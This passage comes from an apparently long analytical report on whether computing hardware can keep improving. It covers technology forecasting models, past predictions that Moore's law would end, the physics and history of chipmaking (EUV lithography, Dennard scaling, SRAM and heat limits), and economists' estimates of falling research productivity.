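The doubling times that Kurzweil reported imply at least 38 doublings between 1910 and 2001. If he had chosen a first machine ten times worse than was typical and a last machine ten times better, those choices would account for about 6.6 doublings. More than 31 would remain, so selection on this scale can't explain most of the growth.

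Kurzweil's choice of machines could easily have affected the shape of the curve. For the period before the transistor, his three-year doubling time implies growth of about 10,000-fold over forty years, while Gray's seven-year one implies only about 50-fold. But Gray's graph also shows the acceleration, and Farmer and Lafond cite two further studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement over long periods. These series are probably not fully independent, because there were few early machines to choose from. The evidence is therefore strong for long-run growth but weak for any exact rate before about 1950.

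### How well do technology trends predict the future?

One technology's history can't show how often trends continue, so Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the costs and production of 62 technologies for *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They then used hindcasting, which meant forecasting later costs from the data available at a past date and comparing those forecasts with what happened.

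They tested six formulas. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 and in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that it only slightly outperformed Moore's law and that the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

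Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to Q^(−w), where Q is total production to date. If Q grows exponentially at a rate g, cost falls exponentially at a rate wg, so the forecast is the same as under Moore's law, where cost falls exponentially with time. The forecasts differ only when production stops growing exponentially, in which case Moore's law predicts that cost will keep falling at the same rate and Wright's law predicts that it will fall more slowly. We therefore can't tell from decades of rapidly growing chip sales which law is right for chips.

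Farmer and Lafond went on to measure how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They began with 66 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks add up, so after a bad year costs continue from their new level and do not return to the old trend line.

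To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond extended the average of the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from the accumulation of shocks. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further ahead one looks. The fraction in front is there because the forecaster also has to estimate K. The formula requires more than three yearly changes, so it can't be applied to only three annual figures, such as those for the price-performance of AI chips from 2023 to 2025.

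Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts, each made from six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model fitted well when it was changed so that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. Forecasts also became more accurate when they used more years of data, which supports the idea that a long trend is better evidence than a short one.

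| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year | Halving time | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 1.4 years | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 1.5 years | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 1.2 years | 0.32 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 6.9 years | 0.15 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | none | 0.22 |

Computing costs fell several times faster than those of most other technologies, and for transistors the average yearly fall was twice the size of a typical shock. With the carry-over included, the model predicts that the cost of a transistor will fall about 150-fold in the ten years after the data end, with a 95% range from 16-fold to 1,400-fold. Farmer and Lafond estimate a chance of about 5% that the price of solar modules would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. The same calculation for transistors over ten years gives a chance of less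 than 1 in 100,000.

That last figure is not believable. The model has no ceiling, so a stall can occur in it only through a very unlikely run of bad shocks. Farmer and Lafond point out that their data include several sudden changes of trend, which were neither large nor common enough to spoil the forecasts. But forecasting well on average across 53 technologies can't establish the odds of a rare event in one of them.

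The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their complete records showed no clear improvement. A forecaster in the past would have had only the early records, and might have trusted a trend that later disappeared. Even for the remaining technologies, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly, as one would expect if some were on S-curves.

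Transistors may turn out to be a case of this kind. According to Hutcheson, they had stopped getting cheaper by 2025. If this lasts for ten years, the model will have assigned almost no probability to what happened.

### Past predictions of the end of Moore's law

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades. In April 2002 the technology journalist Fixmer (2002) already wrote in *Internet Insight* of "perennial predictions" that it would collide with the laws of physics. A month later the computer scientist Hal Finney (2002), in *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, passed on a trade-press forecast that CMOS, the standard type of transistor circuit, would reach its limits in about ten years, with no successor in sight. Almost 25 years later the industry still uses CMOS, and transistor counts are still rising.

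Tuomi made a similar prediction on economic grounds. He argued that the chip industry had run into trouble several times and had recovered each time because a new market appeared: first calculators, later the personal computer, then the internet. He expected this self-sustaining growth to end soon, because computing was becoming such a large part of the economy that limits on demand would constrain it. Exponential growth, he wrote, "usually ends when it starts to matter". AI has since become another such market. Kurzweil expected shrinking to end by 2019, and that date has also passed.

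Many of these forecasts went wrong because they considered only known techniques. The industry's own 2001 roadmap, for example, warned that within 10 to 15 years "most of the known technological capabilities" would approach or reach their limits. That could be true without applying to techniques that engineers had yet to develop. Experts' inability to see a way past an obstacle ten years ahead is only weak evidence that no way exists.

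But past failed predictions of the end of Moore's law don't show that the next one will fail. Only one prediction of a final end can come true, and nobody needs to make another after that, so a long series of failed predictions would precede the end whenever it came.

Whether past forecasts were right also depends on what counts as Moore's law. Some of the pessimists of 2002 were right about something important. Clock speeds levelled off almost at once, Dennard scaling failed soon afterwards, and the price and capacity of DRAM stopped following their exponential trend around 2010. If "Moore's law" had referred to the speed of a single processor, people would now remember their warnings as correct.

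The record is also consistent with both steady growth and growth that gradually slows. In *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, Zhang (2022) found that transistor density now takes more than three years to double, and proposed a curve with no ceiling on which each doubling takes a little longer than the last. Zhang expects the curve to hold for another 20 years. If anything, the curve slows too little, because a doubling time of two years in 1971 would have lengthened to only about 2.4 years by 2025, well short of the three years Zhang found.

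The false alarms give the most reason to doubt a forecast that growth will stop because one technique is running out, since engineers have repeatedly found another. They give less reason for doubt when the next step needs a particular result that has no known substitute. Whether computing is in that position depends on what the next steps in hardware require.

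## Which other sciences does better hardware depend on?

Making an advanced chip takes results from optics, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science, quantum physics, heat transfer and metrology (the science of measurement), so step 2 of the supporting-science argument is well founded. Step 3 has also come true, since chip makers have waited years for results they had planned on, and in one case the result was physically impossible. Computing power still kept growing, usually because chip makers found another way.

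### How an advanced chip is made

Manufacturers make chips on a polished disc of silicon, called a wafer, by building up patterns layer by layer. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, compares lithography, the printing of these patterns, to developing a photograph. Light carries the circuit pattern from a mask to the wafer, which is coated with light-sensitive chemicals called photoresist. The photoresist changes where light strikes it, and the resulting pattern determines where the manufacturer removes or adds material. An advanced chip requires dozens of repetitions of this process.

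Optics sets the size of the smallest feature. Diefendorff (2000), in *Extreme Lithography*, gives two formulas:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ/NA

depth of focus = k₂ × λ/NA²

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics bring to the wafer. The factors k₁ and k₂ depend on the resist and the rest of the process. With k₁ = 0.5, light of 193 nanometres (nm) and an aperture of 0.6 print features of about 160 nm, while light of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33 print features of about 20 nm. A wider aperture also gives finer features, but it reduces the depth of focus faster than it reduces feature size, so the wafer has to be flatter and the machine has to position it more precisely.

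Better photoresists depend on chemistry, but quantum physics complicates the problem because light arrives as separate photons, at random. If a small area receives N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N, or 1/√N of the total. Halving the area's length and width leaves a quarter as many photons and doubles that fraction. A 13.5 nm photon also carries 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose of energy contains one fourteenth as many photons. This randomness causes ragged lines and missing contact holes, according to Hogan (2019), in *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is – Finally – Ready*. Bernd Geh of the optics company Zeiss calculated that photon statistics alone would put a coefficient for the effect at about 0.75. The observed value was between 4 and 8, so better resists and etching could still reduce the effect a lot. A brighter light source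 also helps by supplying more photons, so progress in plasma physics can make up for some slowness in chemistry.

The electrical parts of the chip depend on solid-state physics and materials science. Manufacturers fire ions into the silicon to control how it conducts, lay down insulating films a few atoms thick, and deposit metal for the wiring. Here too, one technique can reduce the demands on another. In their 1974 experiments, Dennard and colleagues precisely implanted boron under the gate, which allowed them to use an insulator 35 nm thick instead of 20 nm. The thicker insulator was easier to make reliably.

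Metrology affects every step, since manufacturers struggle to correct errors they can't detect. Erik Loopstra, who helped lead the development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) optics, put this more strongly in SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*: "Everything you can measure, you can manufacture." Before that development, the American laboratories that built an early EUV machine could shape its mirrors only after developing an instrument accurate to 0.044 nm, less than the width of an atom. Masks were harder. Diefendorff reports that the laboratories' process added 0.011 defects per square centimetre, or an average of 1.5 over a mask's active area of 135 square centimetres. If defects fell at random, fewer than one mask in four would have none. Optical inspection could find defects only down to about 80 nm, and the project had to remove or smooth over smaller ones.

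### How leakage ended Dennard scaling

Dennard scaling required the voltage to fall in proportion to the size of the transistor. Designers could not keep lowering it, because a transistor never switches off completely. The gate turns the current on at a threshold voltage. Below that voltage the current falls exponentially but does not stop, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the transistor's energy barrier. How steeply the current falls depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. The thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, however small the transistor.

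The figures in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) imply that leakage grows about tenfold for every 80 millivolts taken off a transistor's threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold from 400 to 200 millivolts would raise leakage about 300-fold. Lowering the supply voltage while keeping the threshold fixed still saves energy, but it makes the transistor slower.

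Dennard and colleagues had recognised in 1974 that the current below the threshold voltage did not scale. They considered dividing the chip's absolute temperature by κ, the same factor by which they shrank its dimensions. With κ = 5, the chip would have had to run at about −213°C. They noted that cooling would also make electrons move more easily, which would upset the rest of the scaling rule. At the time, leakage worried them mainly in memory circuits.

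Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s. According to Horowitz and colleagues, they then fell in proportion to feature size until the 130 nm generation of the early 2000s, and have fallen slowly since. Shape of Code reports that lowering the voltage further becomes difficult at about 1 volt.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives a formula for the power a chip uses per unit area, which it gives off as heat. This power is the number of switches per unit area, times the capacitance of each (the charge it stores per volt), times the clock rate, times the square of the voltage. Under Dennard scaling, the changes in these factors cancel out only because the square of the voltage falls by a factor of κ². If the voltage stays fixed, power per unit area rises by a factor of κ² every generation, which means it doubles with the usual κ of 1.4.

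Design choices contributed as well as physics. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit area had already risen about 30-fold while voltages were roughly following the rule, chiefly because designers had raised clock rates much faster than transistors alone allowed. The industry therefore had little room for further increases when voltages stopped falling.

Heat led Intel to cancel a processor planned to run at 5 to 7 gigahertz, chip designer Roddy Urquhart recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*. An Intel processor from 2014 had 1.4 billion transistors, compared with 125 million in a 2004 model, but its clock ran only marginally faster, according to *A Decade at the Ceiling*, also in Semiconductor Engineering. Most makers used the extra transistors to add cores, a shift that *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh,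 Blem and colleagues, 2013) dates to 2004.

Using several cores saves energy because two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and slower cores can run at a lower voltage. The energy of an operation depends on the square of the voltage, so a drop from 1 volt to 0.7 would halve it. But this doesn't replace Dennard scaling. According to an analysis quoted by the chip company Rambus, energy efficiency improves by at most 40% per generation for a given chip area. If transistor counts double each generation, only 70% of the transistors can work at once after one generation at constant speed and power, and 34% after three. Engineers call the idle part "dark silicon".

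No discovery in materials science could have kept the old scaling going at room temperature, because the thermal voltage follows from basic physics. Researchers in the supporting sciences had predicted this obstacle thirty years in advance.

### New insulators and new transistor shapes

Current also leaked through the insulator under the gate. In the 1974 design, the channel was 50 times as long as the insulator was thick, so a 50 nm channel would need an insulator 1 nm thick, which is only a few atoms. Electrons cross such a thin layer by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets particles through a barrier they lack the energy to get over. Tunnelling grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner, and according to Shape of Code, the leakage became significant when the insulator was less than about seven atoms thick.

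Materials science provided a way to reduce leakage through the gate's insulator. The gate's control over the channel depends on the insulator's dielectric constant, which measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field, divided by its thickness. A material with five times the constant of silicon dioxide can therefore be five times as thick and give the same control, while letting far fewer electrons through. In 2007 chip makers redesigned the gate around such materials, notably hafnium oxide. But the new insulators did not change the thermal voltage, so they could not revive Dennard scaling. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* notes that the power lost to leakage still approaches the power that transistors use for switching.

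Changing the transistor's shape reduced another source of leakage. In a short, flat transistor, the electric field of the contact that collects the current reaches under the gate and weakens the gate's control. From 2012, as Jones recounts on Soft Machines, manufacturers turned the channel on its side to form an upright fin, with the gate covering its faces. In the newest "2 nm" generation the gate surrounds the channel completely. (Names like "2 nm" are marketing labels and no longer measure any part of the transistor.)

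These changes kept transistors shrinking, but more and more slowly. Jones used the spacing of gates and wires to calculate the smallest area a transistor can occupy. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002 and grew slightly more slowly until 2009. Fins prolonged the trend for about another decade, but density had levelled off markedly by the 2 nm generation.

Each new generation also brings smaller gains than before. A classic generation with κ = 1.4 doubled the number of transistors in a given area, made them 40% faster and cut the energy of each switching event by 64%. Lapedus reports in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the 2 nm process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, offers either 15% more speed or 30% less power than the previous generation, with at least 15% more density. Intel and Samsung have switched to the same transistor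 shape but have not overtaken TSMC. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* gives densities of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC, 238 million for Intel and 231 million for Samsung.

### Why EUV lithography came late

The best-documented case of a late technology is in lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light could print finer patterns than any ultraviolet light then in use, but no lens could focus it. In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, read a paper by Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee on a new kind of mirror that could reflect EUV light. He used such mirrors to form an image and presented the result in 1986 to a "highly skeptical" audience.

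The mirrors consist of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers reflects a little light, and the layers are just thick enough for the reflected waves to reinforce one another. Even so, each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after a dozen reflections 1.4% (0.7¹²) is left. Mirrors that reflected 72% would deliver 40% more light to the wafer.

A modern machine makes the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each 30 micrometres across. In *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*, Polek, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe how a weak laser pulse prepares the droplet and a strong one then heats it into a plasma, a gas of ions and free electrons. The heat strips 8 to 14 electrons from each tin atom, and the resulting ions radiate strongly near 13.5 nm.

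Early planners expected all this to be ready long before it was. The dates below come from VerWey and Diefendorff.

| When | Plan or event |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | EUV LLC, a research consortium led by Intel, aims to have a machine ready for factories in 2004 |
| 2000 | The consortium schedules production machines for late 2005, at about $15 million each |
| Mid-2000s | Three manufacturers promise production machines by 2009 |
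| 2010 | The Dutch company ASML ships a pre-production machine costing $120 million |
| 2013 | ASML ships its first production machine |
| 2019 | The first products with EUV-made chips go on sale |

The light source delayed EUV lithography machines the longest. The consortium's prototype used a 1,700-watt laser and a jet of xenon gas to produce 10 watts of EUV light, of which about 1 watt reached the mask. Its designers expected it to process ten wafers an hour at that power, compared with about 80 for ordinary machines. Tin later proved better than xenon, but output stayed at a few watts for years. It then rose from about 25 watts in 2012 to 250 watts five years later, according to ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*.

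*EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2021), ASML's own account of this work, describes both scientific and engineering delays. The team got stuck at 80 watts and spent about a year going back to the fundamentals. It then reached 160 watts and soon more than 200. The last six months before 250 watts were the most frustrating, although by then the team understood the science and had only engineering adjustments left.

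Meanwhile, chip makers kept using 193 nm light. They had planned to move to 157 nm first, but that needed lenses made of calcium fluoride, one of the few materials that transmit such light. Immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to widen the aperture, made the move unnecessary. Manufacturers also printed a single layer in several passes, each with a different mask. In the late 1990s the industry considered 193 nm light inadequate for features much below 100 nm, according to Nanowerk (2014), but VerWey reports that manufacturers eventually used it to print "7 nm" chips. ASML estimates that this takes 34 lithography steps, compared with nine for EUV.

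The delay therefore raised costs without ending Moore's law. VerWey adds that the older method's success made EUV less urgent, so having an alternative may have caused some of the delay. That complicates the case as evidence for the supporting-science argument. Without an alternative, the industry would have had more reason to hurry but no way to keep shrinking transistors while it waited.

By 2000 the consortium's scientists saw no remaining "showstoppers" for their prototype. They largely knew how to print a pattern, and the next 19 years went mainly into making the machines powerful, clean and reliable enough to pay for themselves. In 2005 one conference speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". Nikon gave up its own EUV machines in 2011 because of the cost. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together committed $6 billion to ASML's programme.

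Plasma physics still limits the light source. Polek and colleagues write that making the source more efficient would require more precise control of the plasma's density and temperature than anyone has today. Models suggest that the best laser wavelength is 2 to 4 micrometres, while current machines use 10.6. The 2026 experiments used a 1-micrometre laser and a thin tin foil. A weak pulse blew a cloud of tin off the foil, and a strong pulse then heated the cloud. With the best delay between pulses, this produced up to 35% more useful light for the same laser energy than heating the foil directly, partly because the thinner plasma absorbed less of its own light. Commercial machines already use a preparatory pulse, so they would probably not gain as much, but the result shows that researchers are still working out the physics of a technology already in use.

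### Memory cells that no longer shrink

The clearest current stall is in static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the same chip as the processor. Each SRAM cell stores one bit with six transistors. In TSMC's 5 nm process, which dates from 2020, the smallest cell measured 0.021 square micrometres. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell in a version of the 3 nm process was the same size, even though other circuits kept shrinking. The cell in the 2 nm memory that TSMC presented in 2025 still measures 0.021 square micrometres.

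TSMC increased its memory density from 32 megabits per square millimetre in the 5 nm process to 38.1, according to figures reported by the journalist Lammers. The gain was 19% in about five years, a rate that would double density every 20 years. Lapedus explains that the latest gain came from shrinking the circuits around the memory cells. This method can add little more, because the cells already cover 80% of the surface, and at their current size they would give only 47.6 megabits per square millimetre if they covered all of it. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that Intel has reached the same cell size and density, so the problem is not limited to TSMC.

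Part of the trouble is the cell's design. The transistors that connect a cell to the rest of the memory must not disturb the stored bit during reading, but must be able to overwrite it during writing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, Daryl Seitzer of the design-software company Synopsys blames the stall on physical limits and variability. Random differences between transistors grow as they shrink, and even rare mismatches matter in a memory with hundreds of millions of cells.

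If a chip is half SRAM and half logic, the circuits that calculate, doubling the density of the logic alone shrinks the chip by only a quarter. SRAM then takes up two thirds of it. The blog post *The pace of progress, 4 years later* calls this a "major bottleneck". Its author had argued in 2021 that transistors still had plenty of room to shrink, and now regrets overlooking SRAM. Designers can keep more of the data in separate memory chips, but moving it back and forth takes time and energy.

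### Wiring and heat

Shrinking a chip makes its transistors faster but not its wires. Dennard and colleagues calculated that dividing every dimension by κ reduces a wire's cross-section by a factor of κ² but its length only by κ, so its resistance rises by a factor of κ. A signal takes as long to travel the shortened wire as it did before, while the transistors become κ times faster. If a wire still has to cross the whole chip, its length stays the same and its delay grows by a factor of κ². The calculation assumes that the metal conducts as well as before, which is no longer true once a wire is about as thin as the distance an electron travels between collisions. The finest wires in current chips are thinner than that.

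New materials and layouts have so far kept wiring from blocking progress. At 2 nm, TSMC cut resistance and capacitance in the lowest layers of connections by up to 20%, according to Lammers. That alone would not offset a full traditional scaling step, which raises resistance by 40%. Manufacturers are also moving power wires to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front without shrinking any features.

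Heat is harder to remove as chips use more power. The temperature difference between a chip and its coolant equals the chip's power times the thermal resistance between them. To stay within 60°C of the coolant, Nvidia's 171-watt chip from 2007 needed a thermal resistance of at most 0.35°C per watt, while its 1,100-watt chip from 2025 needs at most 0.055. Hotter transistors also leak more current, which produces more heat. Spreading the work over more silicon and cooling it with liquid both help, and companies buy 1,100-watt chips in large numbers, so for now heat is mainly an engineering problem and an expense. It would become more serious if manufacturers stacked layers of transistors.

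### The next EUV machines

High-NA EUV machines use the same light as other EUV machines but raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By Diefendorff's formulas, features can then be 40% smaller, so up to 2.8 times as many fit in the same area. The same formulas show the depth of focus falling by nearly two thirds.

In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship a logic chip made with High-NA EUV in high volume, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel uses High-NA for certain layers of some Panther Lake processors, with yields that match those of the older EUV machines. But Intel can also print these layers on the older machines, so the chips do not yet depend on High-NA. In September ASML (2026) announced that Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA, including those for tests and research.

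High-NA machines also make large chips harder to produce, because with today's six-inch masks they expose only half the usual area at once. Designers must fit the chip into that area or stitch two exposures together. The limit affects AI processors, the largest of which nearly fill the area an ordinary machine exposes. Intel is campaigning for masks twice as long, which would require mask makers and their suppliers to replace much of their equipment.

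How quickly other companies follow may depend on cost. VerWey cites a reported price of $350 million for an EUV machine in 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel has championed High-NA EUV chipmaking tools* lists cost among the reasons wide adoption could be delayed. Companies can instead pass a wafer through an older EUV machine more than once, much as manufacturers did with 193 nm light. The Korean memory maker SK hynix has nevertheless installed a High-NA machine to prepare for mass production, according to TrendForce.

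### Has a missing science ever stopped growth?

These obstacles stopped particular kinds of progress, some of them for good. Clock speeds have barely risen in twenty years, and SRAM cells have stayed the same size since 2020. Computing power as a whole kept growing because of other changes, such as specialised circuits, more cores and more silicon.

Missing knowledge was seldom the main reason for delay. The thin gate insulator comes closest to fitting the supporting-science argument, since the next step required a different material and materials science supplied one. With EUV, scientists formed an image in the 1980s, and most of the delay came afterwards, while engineers made the process fast and cheap enough. This distinction matters less for a forecast of computing power than it may seem, because a technology that arrives 14 years late delays whatever depends on it, whether the missing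 part is a theory or a bright enough light source.

Supporting sciences have failed more often than the smooth growth in transistor counts suggests. IBM and NTT abandoned one form of X-ray lithography because they could not solve its manufacturing problems with masks. Nikon gave up on printing with electron beams, which was too slow. The industry survived these failures because it had several candidates under development. It was bad at guessing which would succeed. In 1997 an industry consortium ranked EUV near the bottom, and researchers at first rated the tin-plasma source last of six. The industry has fewer alternatives now. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so a failure there would be harder to work around.

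*The pace of progress, 4 years later* notes that the industry's roadmap has postponed lines with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033. The roadmap suggests that better packaging and layout have made finer lines less urgent, just as multiple exposures once made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography less urgent. The author can't tell whether the delay shows that shrinking has reached a plateau or that manufacturers keep finding easier gains elsewhere.

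Past cases suggest that a slowdown is more likely than a sudden stall, because each obstacle affected only some sources of growth and engineers could turn to others. But those other sources have generally produced less growth than Dennard scaling did.

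## Is progress in those sciences getting harder, and do slow fields hold back fast ones?

Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip has taken more research than the one before, and economists have found a similar pattern in most other fields they have measured. There is less evidence that slow fields hold back fast ones. The best-known prediction that a slow field would do so, made about AI in 2011, has so far been largely wrong, because developers found a way to advance without the slow science.

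### How much research each doubling takes

The standard estimate for Moore's law comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The paper collects the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014. It divides each year's spending by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of such men the money could have hired. A researcher paid half as much as another counts half as much, so the measure partly allows for differences in talent.

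For output, they assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout, which is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The result depends on whose research is counted. Many of these companies also did research unrelated to transistors. In 1970 three quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several ways of counting the research.

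| Research spending counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Each firm's spending, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other kinds of chips | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| All spending by specialist chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other kinds of chips | 26-fold | 7.6% |
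| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% |

The last figure reflects Intel's growth more than the difficulty of improving transistors. In 1971 Intel was a new company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its spending had far more room to grow than the industry's.

Other fields showed similar declines. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the United States economy as a whole, it fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s to the early 2000s. One explanation, which Bloom and colleagues take from the economist Benjamin Jones, is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. Inventors have been getting their first patents at older ages, and research teams have been getting larger.

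None of this measures optics, plasma physics or materials science directly. Bloom and colleagues considered whether chip makers benefit from discoveries in other branches of materials science. Such discoveries would raise the measured productivity of chip research, so that productivity fell despite any outside help. But we can't tell from the figures whether the problems in chip making became harder or outside help became scarcer, since either would lower measured productivity.

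### Why steady growth needs growing effort

Economists describe the link between research and progress with an ideas equation. In its simplest form it is:

growth rate of A = α × S

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, S is research effort, and α is research productivity. If α were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep A growing exponentially for ever, and 18 times as many would have made transistor counts grow 18 times as fast. This didn't happen, so a more general version has two more terms:

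growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent β measures how much harder further growth becomes as the technology advances and researchers use up the easier ideas. The exponent λ is usually assumed to be at most one, and it is lower when additional researchers duplicate more of one another's work. For A to keep growing at a constant rate g, S^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so S must grow exponentially too, at a rate of βg/λ.

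For chips, g was 35% and S grew by 6.8% a year, so β/λ was about 0.2. Each doubling of transistor counts therefore took about 14% more researchers than the last. Chip research did get harder, but only modestly compared with other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an estimate of β/λ for the whole economy of 3.1, later revised to 2.4. At these values, a doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of transistor counts, but less than half a doubling of the economy's productivity. For software, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, relies on estimates of about 1.25 doublings per doubling of research effort.

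If λ is 1, the equation also suggests that progress would slow but not stall if research effort stopped growing. The doubling time would lengthen from two years to four after about 15 years, and to six after about 30.

The speed of that slowdown is uncertain because the data determine only the ratio of β to λ. If λ were 0.5, β would be about 0.1, and the doubling time would take about 30 years to reach four years. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites an analysis of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which suggests a λ well below 1. Growth would then slow more gradually if effort levelled off. But a lagging science would also be harder to speed up, because doubling the number of researchers would fall well short of doubling the rate of progress.

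The chip figures also count against Kurzweil's feedback model, in which better computers and an exponentially growing budget make growth accelerate. Chip researchers had both between 1971 and 2014, yet transistor counts grew only at a constant percentage rate. The blogger behind Nintil asks why research should get harder faster than its tools improve, since physicists now build colliders with much better equipment than Marie Curie had, and admits to having no good explanation.

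The main weakness of the ideas equation for step 3 of the supporting-science argument is that it treats progress as smooth. It can describe a field where each advance takes more work than the last, but not one where a single missing result blocks all further progress, however many people are looking for it.

### Objections to the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They first object to the equation's definition of an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because transistor counts were rising more than a million times as fast by the end of that period, with only 18 times the research effort.

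Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that they were studying exponential growth. This is a good answer for forecasts of computing power, because the dispute is about whether exponential growth can continue, and so about how much research each percentage gain takes.

Guzey and colleagues also doubt the 18-fold figure. They start from the 8-fold figure, which excludes research outside semiconductors. They halve it on the assumption that much semiconductor research now goes into other products, such as solar cells and sensors. They then suppose that the most talented people moved into software, so that the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas as before. Together these steps remove the whole decline. But the last two factors are guesses, meant only to show how fragile the estimate is. Guzey and colleagues think it implausible that the effort needed for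 a doubling stayed constant.

Another possible explanation is that Intel, which dominated the industry's research spending, became inefficient. Nintil tested this by counting only TSMC and the equipment makers, which work on fitting more transistors onto a chip and leave chip design to others. Their research effort, adjusted for wages, rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil concludes that the original result stands. The recalculation implies an even faster decline, since an 8-fold rise in 20 years is about 10% a year. Part of the rise probably reflects TSMC's own growth, though, as with Intel after 1971.

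Bloom and colleagues may also overstate output, because transistor counts now seem to double only about every three years. Even if research effort had not grown since 2014, that pace would make the fall in productivity 27-fold instead of 18-fold.

Transistor counts may be too narrow a measure of progress. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, accepts that transistor density may now take ten years to double, but argues that engineers have turned to other parts of the system, such as the connections between chips, and that good ideas are not running out. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown faster than transistor counts, which gives this view some support. A fair estimate of research productivity would also have to count the research behind these other improvements, and Kressel acknowledges that there is no reliable general measure of progress in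 computing systems.

### Are there fewer ideas, or do ideas bring less growth?

Newer studies measure ideas more directly, by counting patents. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per dollar of research spending was rising. According to the magazine Asterisk, which described an earlier version, the average firm's patents per research dollar had risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data were too variable to rule out no change. Breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, had tripled per research dollar. However, firms' growth declined after allowing for the growth in their patents.

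Asterisk concludes that the problem is markets, which no longer reward the most innovative firms as they once did. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, offers another explanation. Research spending became more effective at raising productivity, but the gains didn't last as long because rivals' innovations made them obsolete sooner.

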